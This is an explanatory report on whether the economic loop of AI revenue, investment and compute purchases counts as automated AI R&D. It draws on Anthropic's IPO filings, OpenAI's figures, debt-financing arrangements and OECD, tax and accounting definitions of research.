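# Revenue, investment and the boundary of automated AI research

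## Two ways AI can speed its own development

AI research and development, or AI R&D, means designing, building and testing better AI systems. Until recently, people did almost all of it. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. These companies also earn billions of dollars a year by selling access to those systems. This gives AI two ways to speed its own development. In the software feedback loop, a better system can do more of the research that leads to its successor. In the economic feedback loop, a better system brings in more money, which buys more computing power to build its successor.

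Every step of the software loop is research. The economic loop runs through customers, lenders and investors, and whether it counts as AI R&D is much less clear. The question comes up when a company says it has automated its research and when a forecaster estimates how fast AI will improve.

### What the computing power is for

"Compute" is the computing power that AI runs on, most of it specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it for training, for experiments and for serving users. Training produces the model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, using a vast body of text and other data, until its predictions are good. Before that, researchers run experiments in which they try out ideas on small models, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Serving users requires inference, which means running the finished model each time someone makes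 a request. A company pays to train a model once but pays for inference on every request, so inference costs grow with the number of customers. AI systems that do research inside the laboratory also need compute for inference.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of a training run by dividing the number of calculations by the speed a chip achieves in practice, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ calculations would need about 11 million chip-hours if its chips had a top speed of just under 10¹⁵ calculations a second and ran at a quarter of that speed. That is almost seven weeks on 10,000 chips, and at $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $22 million.

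Final training runs are the smaller part of what AI developers spend on R&D compute. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two far smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest pays for exploration, because frontier companies have many plausible ideas and finding out which work at scale is expensive.

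Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. The expenses were $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for compute to serve users, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. Even with a generous margin of error, revenue covered only about half of expenses. Developers fill gaps like this with outside finance, meaning money from share sales, loans, leases or suppliers.

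### The software feedback loop

Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant why the program that trains the next model leaves half its chips idle, and the assistant finds the fault in an afternoon. The next model then costs less to train, or performs better for the same cost, and it serves as a better coding assistant.

That is the software feedback loop on a small scale. AI does some of the research that improves algorithms, data or methods. Those improvements yield a more capable AI on the same chips, which then does more of the research and does it better. If a model needs half as many chips to run, developers can also run twice as many copies of it. Chan and colleagues describe the result as a growing research workforce. They estimate that the compute one leading developer has today could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI reaches that standard at present running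 costs.

Researchers track this kind of progress as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. A large jump came around September 2024 with new techniques for the later stage of training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from general data. Epoch AI estimates that spending about $2 million on these techniques let a model with $20 million of initial training match one with $200 million. Forecasters often multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get a single quantity called effective compute. A laboratory that triples its efficiency has three times as much effective compute even if it buys no chips, and six times as much if it also doubles its chips.

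None of this requires building a factory. The main delay is the time needed to train a leading model, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts at about three months.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If a café raises its prices by 1% and sells 2% fewer coffees, the price elasticity of its sales is minus two. In the software loop, the relevant elasticity measures how much the rate of new improvements changes when the efficiency AI has already reached rises by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows that growth accelerates on its own only if this elasticity, added up over every path around the loop, is greater than one.

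To see why, suppose efficiency doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, improvements arrive about 41% faster, but they now add to a base twice as large, so the percentage growth rate falls. If the elasticity is 1.2, improvements arrive about 130% faster and the percentage growth rate rises. Cunningham and colleagues call the second case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if inputs from outside the loop don't grow. Several things can lower the elasticity. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips that the laboratory may not have, and some research tasks may stay beyond AI. Using a rough calculation from current data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is below the threshold today but getting stronger.

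### The economic feedback loop

Chatbot subscriptions are an everyday example. People who find a chatbot useful pay for it each month. The company spends part of that revenue on chips, which it uses to train a better model, run more experiments and serve more people. The better chatbot then attracts more subscribers. This loop could work even if humans did all the research, because revenue from better AI would still pay for more compute, which would make AI better.

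Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gives much the same account of the business in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Friar describes a "flywheel" in which compute drives research, research improves products, and the revenue pays for more compute. As evidence, Friar cites OpenAI's revenue and compute, which both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. But Friar is arguing for OpenAI's own business model, and the figures would look the same if investors had paid for the chips first and customers had followed.

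The loop could be strong. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that a company with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better one, so its revenue might more than double. This holds only while customers want more. Once the revenue from an extra chip drops below the cost of making it, nobody has a commercial reason to buy one.

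The loop is also slow. Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to computing capacity years in advance, and new chip factories take years to build. AI companies therefore need money well before they earn the revenue meant to justify it, and much of that money comes through other companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and other hyperscalers, which own very large cloud data centres, buy chips and rent them out. These purchases count as capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed that the combined capital expenditure of five hyperscalers was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. To judge whether the revenue will come, lenders and investors often look at run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run-rate of $12 billion, regardless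 of what it earns later.

Economists also study the loop at the scale of a whole country. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI raises total output and the higher output funds further research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same equations can describe a single AI firm if the variable for national output stands for the firm's revenue instead. They think the single-firm loop is already under way.

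The economic loop is distinct from AI's direct contributions to hardware. AI can help design better chips, and robots might one day build the chip factories. In those cases AI does some of the work of producing compute. The economic loop only requires AI to earn the money for compute, no matter who makes the chips.

A modeller who includes spending on compute has to decide what determines it. If the modeller assumes that spending triples every year, it is exogenous, meaning that it is set outside the model and nothing AI does in the model can change it. If the modeller assumes instead that a laboratory spends half its revenue on chips, and that revenue depends on how capable its AI is, the spending is endogenous, meaning that the model calculates it. Acceleration that relies on growth in compute can count as self-sustaining only if that growth is endogenous, because exogenous growth is help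 from outside.

### Good's argument

The idea that AI could improve itself is older than the AI industry. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do with their mind. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

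Economists have since disputed Good's word "unquestionably". In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe how Aghion, Jones and Jones reduced the argument to one equation, in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on how capable it already is. Growth fades towards zero if each further step is harder than the last, but capability goes to infinity in a finite time if returns increase. Good's reasoning shows that the loop exists, but whether it leads to an explosion depends on how strong the loop is.

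Good did consider funding, at least for the first machine. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes". Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of one Keynes, or about £100 million, and thought even this "might be difficult to obtain without first building the machine". Good hoped that, by about 1980, impressive feats by people and computers working closely together would bring in large grants.

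Good discusses only the design of the machines that come afterwards. He does suggest that a machine could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", but he does not say who would pay for it. This was a small omission in a speculative paper in 1965, but it is harder to overlook now that OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### A laboratory where people only raise the money

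At Larkmoor, a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems come up with the research ideas, write the code, run the experiments, decide which results to trust, and train and test each new model. No human has done any research there for a year. The people who remain set prices, sign up customers, meet investors, and negotiate loans and data centre leases. They raise all the money Larkmoor spends. Has Larkmoor fully automated its AI R&D?

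There is a good case for treating research and paying for it as separate activities. A chemist who lives on government grants still does the chemistry. There is also a case against separating them, because AI experiments consist of running chips, which makes compute an ingredient of the research in a way that a grant is not an ingredient of chemistry. If Larkmoor's human staff all left tomorrow, its AI systems could go on improving their algorithms with the chips they had, for as long as somebody had paid the rent and electricity. But they would get no more chips, so their progress would slow if it had depended on a growing supply.

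The answer affects when a milestone counts as reached, how fast progress can go, and where people could still stop it. Many people would take full automation as the sign that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own more capable successors, has begun, but writers define that term differently. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) found that some use it for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or for a process that runs with full autonomy. Larkmoor easily meets the loosest definition, but whether it meets the strictest depends on whether autonomy includes paying the bills. The two loops also run at very different speeds. According to 80,000 Hours, people who stress algorithms tend to expect an intelligence explosion that lasts three to twelve months, while those who stress chips and robots expect a gradual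 acceleration over five to twenty years. The software loop's timetable therefore does not apply to a forecast that depends on reinvested revenue. Larkmoor's staff can halt the growth of its compute by refusing to raise more money, but research could continue on chips that Larkmoor already owns and can afford to run. To stop that research, someone would have to be able to pause the work in the data centre itself, an option that Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare.

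## Tracing the money from AI products and investors to new compute

Until October 2026, the only sources for tracing this money were leaks, press reports and whatever the companies chose to publish. Anthropic then had to disclose its finances because it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came out on 26 October, and a week later the company added results up to the end of September. OpenAI has also filed, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Information about OpenAI's finances still comes from its executives and reporters, so Anthropic's figures are much more reliable.

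### From a better model to revenue

A developer earns nothing from a new model until customers can use it. Businesses often pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, instead of buying a subscription. In July 2026 OpenAI charged $0.20 per million tokens sent to its GPT-5.6 Luna model and $1.20 per million tokens the model returned, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026).

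Metered revenue starts on the first day, but usage takes months to build. Friar reports in the same piece that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. If these averages leave out people who stopped using it, the typical new user's usage grows more slowly.

Spending by business customers can grow much faster. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third. Even at the lower rate, quarterly revenue would be nearly five times as high after a year.

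Better models don't always bring in more money, because rivals improve too and prices fall. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% in July. Anthropic reports that lower prices on new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. When prices fall, customers receive part of the gain from a better model, and the developer can't spend that part on compute.

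The revenue is also less secure than its growth suggests. In *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) notes that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of the revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with Anthropic for users.

### What serving customers leaves over

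Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute for serving users. The cloud companies that resell its models also took a cut of $360 million that year, or 8% of revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Here the software loop can strengthen the economic loop. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped the company's engineers rewrite the software that serves its models and cut serving costs by 20%. If the number of requests stayed the same, a saving of that size would free as much as a fifth of the serving chips, which the company could give to its researchers.

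The saving might not leave more chips for research, though. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) expects cheaper AI to increase total use. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's nineteenth-century observation that efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If demand grows that much, serving customers will take more chips than the saving released. The company would then earn more, but its researchers would have to wait for it to buy new chips with that money.

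### Whether revenue follows compute

OpenAI's flywheel includes a causal claim. Friar measures compute in gigawatts of electrical power at the data centres OpenAI uses, and revenue as an annual run-rate.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

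Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that OpenAI would have won customers faster if it had had more of it.

The last column is very steady, but it has only three rows, and any two quantities that triple every year will keep a steady ratio whether or not one causes the other. The steadiness also depends on the unit. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million. Annual revenue per H100 equivalent fell from roughly $19,000 to $11,500, so revenue tracked electricity much more closely than computing power.

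Scarce compute could still limit sales. A developer without enough chips has to turn customers away, slow the service down or ration its best model, all of which reduce revenue. But revenue could also drive spending on compute, and Friar's account of how OpenAI buys capacity supports this. The company commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals", so it adds compute where it already sees or expects revenue. Better models may also have brought in both the customers and the investors who paid for the chips.

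Anthropic's results help separate these explanations. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that Anthropic earned just under 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 two quarters later. That ratio could not have tripled in six months if the amount of compute had fixed revenue. Customers wanted the product more, the company used its chips better, or it moved chips from research to serving customers.

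Anthropic's spending in the next quarter supports Friar's point about scarcity. The company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A company pays that premium only if it has work waiting for the chips. Demand seems to have come first here and led Anthropic to buy compute, which then allowed more sales. Causation probably runs in both directions, and we can't tell from OpenAI's three pairs of numbers how much runs each way. A data centre that opened months late for reasons unrelated to demand would be more informative, because if revenue fell behind until it opened, compute was the limit.

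### How much of the compute customers pay for

The share of a laboratory's compute bill that customers pay depends on which expenses one deducts from revenue first. The most generous method divides revenue by the cost of compute and ignores every other expense. A stricter method first subtracts staff and all other non-compute expenses from revenue, and counts only what is left. The remainder equals the compute bill minus the operating loss. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on compute and makes an operating loss of $3 billion, then by this method its customers have covered $7 billion of the compute, or 70%.

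OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at $16.3 billion. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, gives Anthropic's 2026 compute costs from the amended filing.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Compute covered after other costs |
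|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.80 | none |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.66 | none to 24% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.77 | 93% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | 94% |

Anthropic has a range for 2025 because the sources disagree. Epoch AI's estimate, based on Anthropic's projections during the year, implies a loss of about $5.2 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the prospectus put the operating loss above $8 billion. Non-cash costs such as stock-based pay may explain part of the gap. If the larger figure is right, the loss exceeded that year's entire compute bill.

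In 2025, investors were paying for research at both companies, and revenue alone could not have sustained it at that scale. Even on Epoch AI's milder estimate, Anthropic's revenue fell $1.1 billion short of the cost of staff, serving users and other items, so outside money had to pay for all of its research and training compute.

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's customers were paying for nearly all of the compute it used. The strict method may understate their share, because the third-quarter costs include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. The first half of the year was the first half-year in which Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used, by $3.9 billion.

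OpenAI has published nothing comparable for late 2026. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute this year, and its run-rate revenue had passed $25 billion by February. At that level, revenue would cover at most half of the compute spending. Revenue has very likely grown since, so the true share should be higher, but how much higher is unknown.

### What investors' money is for

Anthropic has raised a lot of capital, even if customers now pay its current bills. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company raised $65 billion in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. In November it priced its IPO at $83 a share. The offering came to $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026). Existing shareholders sold some of those shares, so Anthropic received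 about $79 billion before fees. It also has $6.2 billion of debt.

Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still held $131 billion. This reserve lets Anthropic sign contracts for far more compute than revenue from its current customers could cover, because a supplier about to spend billions on a data centre wants to know that the tenant can pay rent even after a bad year.

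Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, which only makes sense if its revenue keeps growing. 吕 reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. At the third-quarter rate, revenue over those twelve months would be $67.8 billion, which is slightly less than the commitments due and leaves nothing for staff. If revenue then stayed flat until the end of 2030, it would total about $288 billion, or 64% of the commitments due by that date.

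Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay its suppliers even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. Tully found that seven large infrastructure contracts were worth $630 billion in total, and that 70% of that value was non-cancellable. If customers left for a rival's better model, the chips would still arrive. Researchers might then get more compute in a year when the company earned less, for as long as the reserve lasted.

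OpenAI relies more heavily on investors. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, and in June CBS News put its valuation at $852 billion. Ortutay reports that it does not plan to list its shares until 2027. It has reportedly cut the target for a new private round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it is seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. 吕 links these cuts to a fall in technology shares and the rising cost of finance for AI infrastructure, which are unrelated to the quality of OpenAI's models. A laboratory's compute growth can therefore slow even while its AI improves on schedule.

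### Lenders, landlords and suppliers

Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million, while its compute costs were around $9 billion. Other companies bought the chips and buildings and rented them to Anthropic.

The largest of these buyers are the hyperscalers. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion. Their older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and office software, have paid for much of this. But The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow,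 meaning that their capital spending exceeds the cash from their operations. They have to cover the difference from savings or by borrowing.

Only part of this money pays for compute at the laboratories that build the most advanced models. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, such as to other cloud customers or systems that choose advertisements. Hyperscaler spending is therefore a poor guide to how much compute is available for AI research.

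Some of the finance comes from banks, insurers and investment funds. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic project. The company announced the project in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion, so it could not possibly have paid for it from sales. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and the systems around them. The arrangement works like this:

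1. Anthropic promises to lease the equipment for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this deal borrows the money from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the equipment. Broadcom, which supplies it, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

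Broadcom puts up no cash unless something goes wrong, but its promise lowers the interest rate on the loan. Investors accepted 5.75% on the largest block of debt that Broadcom supports, which is $24 billion, and wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't support. The 2.75-point difference would come to $660 million a year on the $24 billion, but this overstates the value of Broadcom's promise because the supported lenders also get repaid first.

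Separate loans of about $15.2 billion pay for five data centres to house equipment for Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, fails to pay. Broadcom and Google both gain from every additional TPU put into use.

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading laboratories. The case is good evidence that investors will lend against revenue a laboratory doesn't yet have, but weaker evidence that they will keep doing so, because it covers one borrower during months when its revenue rose about fivefold. Anthropic is more cautious, and warned in the amended filing that some partners depend on outside lenders and that capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more if credit tightened. About $213.8 billion of its commitments carry termination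 rights or conditions, such as the partner obtaining financing.

Suppliers also invest in their customers. In April 2026 Amazon, which had already put $8 billion into Anthropic, agreed to invest $5 billion more immediately and up to $20 billion later if Anthropic met certain milestones. Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, supply it with compute, buy its models and sell competing models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic warns in the filing that such suppliers could put their own need for compute first. Suppliers that hold Anthropic's non-voting shares, which belong mainly to "strategic business partners", get no ordinary say in how the company is run through those shares.

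These deals don't prove that demand is fake. A supplier that finances a customer on condition that the customer buys its products may be making a sensible investment, though its success still depends on demand from final customers. The customer's first orders aren't evidence of that demand, because they were a condition of the financing. The test for AI is whether final customers, who receive no money from suppliers, keep paying.

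### DeepSeek and a trading fund

The Chinese developer DeepSeek got its first compute without selling any AI product. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded High-Flyer, a fund that uses machine learning to trade on China's stock market. High-Flyer assembled around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before DeepSeek existed, and it paid for DeepSeek's early research. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that its problem was the US restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money.

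High-Flyer's software chose the trades, so AI arguably earned this money too. But a better DeepSeek model did not automatically make the fund richer, so the loop did not close. The research budget depended on the success of a different business and on its owner's willingness to spend the profits. DeepSeek has since begun to charge for access to its models, which gives it some revenue of its own. Its early history shows that a laboratory can become a leading one without the economic loop if it has a rich and patient backer. It also shows a limit on the loop, because a government can stop even a well-funded laboratory from buying chips.

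### From a signed contract to running chips

How quickly a company can turn money into compute depends on how it buys. The fastest way is to rent chips that are already running in a data centre. Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026, and the higher price helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss. From May to October, it also signed deals with a rival developer, Elon Musk's SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

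New chips take longer. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running for OpenAI one and a half to six months after Nvidia sells it, with a middle estimate of about three months. A buyer may also have to wait to get the chips. In the TPU deal, lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Epoch AI expects them to have released about $24 billion by the summer of 2027, more than a year and a half after Anthropic announced the project.

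Entirely new sites take longest because developers need land, permits, a large power connection and a building before they can install chips. The initial prospectus listed $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic signed the contracts for this capacity based on a guess about what its models will be able to do, and what people will pay for them, several model generations from now.

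Training a leading model adds about three months to each turn of the economic loop. If the company rents existing chips, revenue from one model can help produce the next within about six months. If it needs new equipment in new buildings, a turn takes around two years, and often longer. Renting can't expand the loop much, because it mostly moves existing chips from one user to another, and the price rises when every laboratory rents whatever is free.

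Financing can shorten the delay by letting a company order chips before the revenue arrives, as Anthropic did in November 2025. But the compute that arrives in a given year then reflects what investors hoped for a year or two earlier. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 can't have come from its 2025 revenue, even if the two figures line up in a table.

### How much of the compute reaches research

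A new chip speeds up AI research only if researchers get to use it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. R&D had received a larger share in 2024. About 60% of Anthropic's estimated spending for 2025 went to R&D.

Research received a smaller share of OpenAI's added cloud spending than of the total. The company's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for R&D compute in 2024 leaves $1.8 billion for serving users, and an even split of the 2025 bill gives about $8.2 billion to each. R&D compute therefore accounted for about $3.2 billion of the $9.5 billion increase, or about a third. The estimates are rough, but a moderate error in any of them would still leave research with well under half of the increase.

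The more of its compute a laboratory pays for out of sales, the more of it must go to serving customers. Compute bought with investors' money doesn't have to serve customers, so all of it can go to research. As a company moves from outside finance to customer revenue, its total compute may therefore grow quickly while its research compute grows much more slowly. It is unclear whether this happened at Anthropic in 2026. Its revenue per dollar of compute tripled between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. A shift of chips towards customers could explain this, but so could higher prices, fuller use of each chip or more efficient software.

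Some compute can't be moved to research. When a cloud company serves Claude to its own customers, Anthropic pays for the chips but may be unable to reassign them. Epoch AI estimates that such compute made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025. The rest is more flexible. A laboratory could run experiments at night on chips that serve office workers by day, or give customers worse service for a month while it trains a new model.

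Labs also divide their research compute among different uses. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest gaps in public knowledge about self-improvement. Without knowing that split, outsiders can trace money to a lab but can't tell how much it adds to the software loop.

### Common mistakes in adding up the money

Anthropic's $895.4 billion in compute commitments is nearly 48 times what it spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026, and some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years, yet people often quote commitments as if they were spending. Published totals also differ, because the later ones include newer deals and the counts cover different contracts. Within five weeks, Almazora's headline put the company's compute bill at $518 billion, Forlini put it at $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully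 counted $630 billion in seven contracts, Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion, and the amended filing gave $895.4 billion. The $69.8 billion due within twelve months is a far better guide than any of these totals to how much compute the company will have next year.

Run-rate revenue causes a similar error. OpenAI reported a run-rate of more than $20 billion for 2025, but its revenue for the year was about $13 billion. Anthropic's run-rate reached about $9 billion at the end of 2025, twice its revenue for that year. Fast growth normally produces this gap, because revenue in the last month is well above the monthly average. But dividing a December run-rate by a full year of compute costs makes customers seem to pay for much more of the compute than they did. With OpenAI's figures for 2025, it raises the apparent revenue per dollar of compute from 80 cents to at least $1.23.

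Losses can mislead in the other direction, by making a company seem to have spent more cash than it did. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. The charge used no cash and did not reduce the company's research budget.

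The hardest mistake to spot is counting the same money more than once. Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon uses it to buy chips. Reporters could accurately report $5 billion of new funding, $5 billion of cloud revenue and $5 billion of capital expenditure. These add up to $15 billion, but Amazon has bought only $5 billion of chips, and no customer outside the two companies has paid for any of them.

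## Deciding which financing work counts as research and development

Before a laboratory such as Anthropic can run an experiment on a new chip, it has to persuade investors, sign a lease, set a budget and decide whether the chip will go to customers or researchers. A researcher also has to choose the experiment, which sounds like research, while persuading investors sounds like finance. Budgeting and chip allocation are harder to classify, and whether a laboratory has fully automated its R&D can depend on whether they count as R&D.

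Statisticians, tax officials and accountants have had to separate research from other business activity for decades. Their rules were not designed for automated laboratories, but they show how people draw the line in practice.

### Official statistics

Governments around the world collect R&D statistics according to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. Under its definition, work must aim at new knowledge or new uses for existing knowledge to count as R&D. It must also be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

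The OECD's manual doesn't count raising, managing or distributing research grants as R&D. The OECD mentions only ministries, research agencies, foundations and charities in that passage, so the exclusion doesn't directly cover a company that sells shares. The nearest rule for companies concerns central finance departments, which provide what the manual calls indirect support. Their staff don't count as R&D personnel, but the company's R&D spending includes a share of their cost as overhead. It excludes all interest on loans.

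The same kind of work can count as R&D in one case and not in another. An accountant who manages the budget of one large research project and works only for that team counts as R&D support staff, but accountants in a general branch that manages the budgets of several projects don't. A manager who plans the scientific side of other people's research counts as a researcher. A feasibility study for a research project is R&D, but market research is not, and a demonstration that shows investors what a technology might do normally isn't either.

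By these rules, the people at Larkmoor, the hypothetical laboratory where humans only raise the money, do no R&D. But the OECD also holds that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D" and that every project needs a researcher, meaning a person. Read literally, this means Larkmoor's AI systems do no R&D either, and R&D statistics would leave out the most automated laboratory in the world. The OECD was trying to separate inventive work from routine changes to products, and in 2015 it probably did not mean to rule on whether machines can do research. The manual is therefore a good guide to which tasks are research, but not to whether AI can perform them.

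Official R&D statistics also combine money from investors with money from customers, so they can't show whether the economic loop has closed. The OECD classes a company's sales revenue, share sales, bank loans and venture capital all as "internal funds". Anthropic's research would therefore count as internally funded both in 2025, when investors paid for it, and in late 2026, when customers were covering nearly all of the compute bill.

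### Tax law and company accounts

Section 41 of the US tax code, *Credit for increasing research activities*, gives companies a tax credit for research. It excludes market research, including advertising and promotions, and activities related to management functions or techniques.

The US Treasury regulation *Qualified research expenses*, from the IRS, lets a company claim for people who conduct research, their immediate supervisors, and people who directly support either group. A secretary who types up laboratory results qualifies, as does a worker who cleans experimental equipment. An accountant who tracks research expenses and an officer who supervises financial matters do not qualify, even if they work in the research department.

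US tax law and the OECD's manual treat senior research managers differently. The tax credit covers only first-line supervision, so a higher-level manager's supervision doesn't qualify "even if that manager is a qualified research scientist". According to IRS guidance, such managers sometimes do qualifying research themselves, but this is usually a minor fraction of their work. The OECD would count the same person as a researcher for planning the science. If a research director two levels above the scientists decides which experiments get chips, that decision counts as R&D in the national statistics but as ordinary management for the tax credit.

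The regulation also gives an example in which two computer companies and an investment bank set up a joint venture to develop a supercomputer. Each computer company has a 30% share and the bank has 40%. If the venture spends $100 on qualifying research before it has a business of its own, each computer company can claim $30 of that. Nobody can claim the bank's $40, because helping to pay for the supercomputer doesn't make the bank a computer developer, and it could not have claimed the credit if it had paid for the research directly.

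People disagree most about how to count equipment. Under ASC 730, the US accounting standard for research costs, a company records equipment as an asset if it has possible uses beyond the current research project. The company counts depreciation, the equipment's yearly loss in value, as an R&D cost to the extent that researchers use the equipment. If the equipment is useful for only one research project, the company counts the whole price as an R&D cost immediately. It excludes general administrative costs unless they clearly relate to research.

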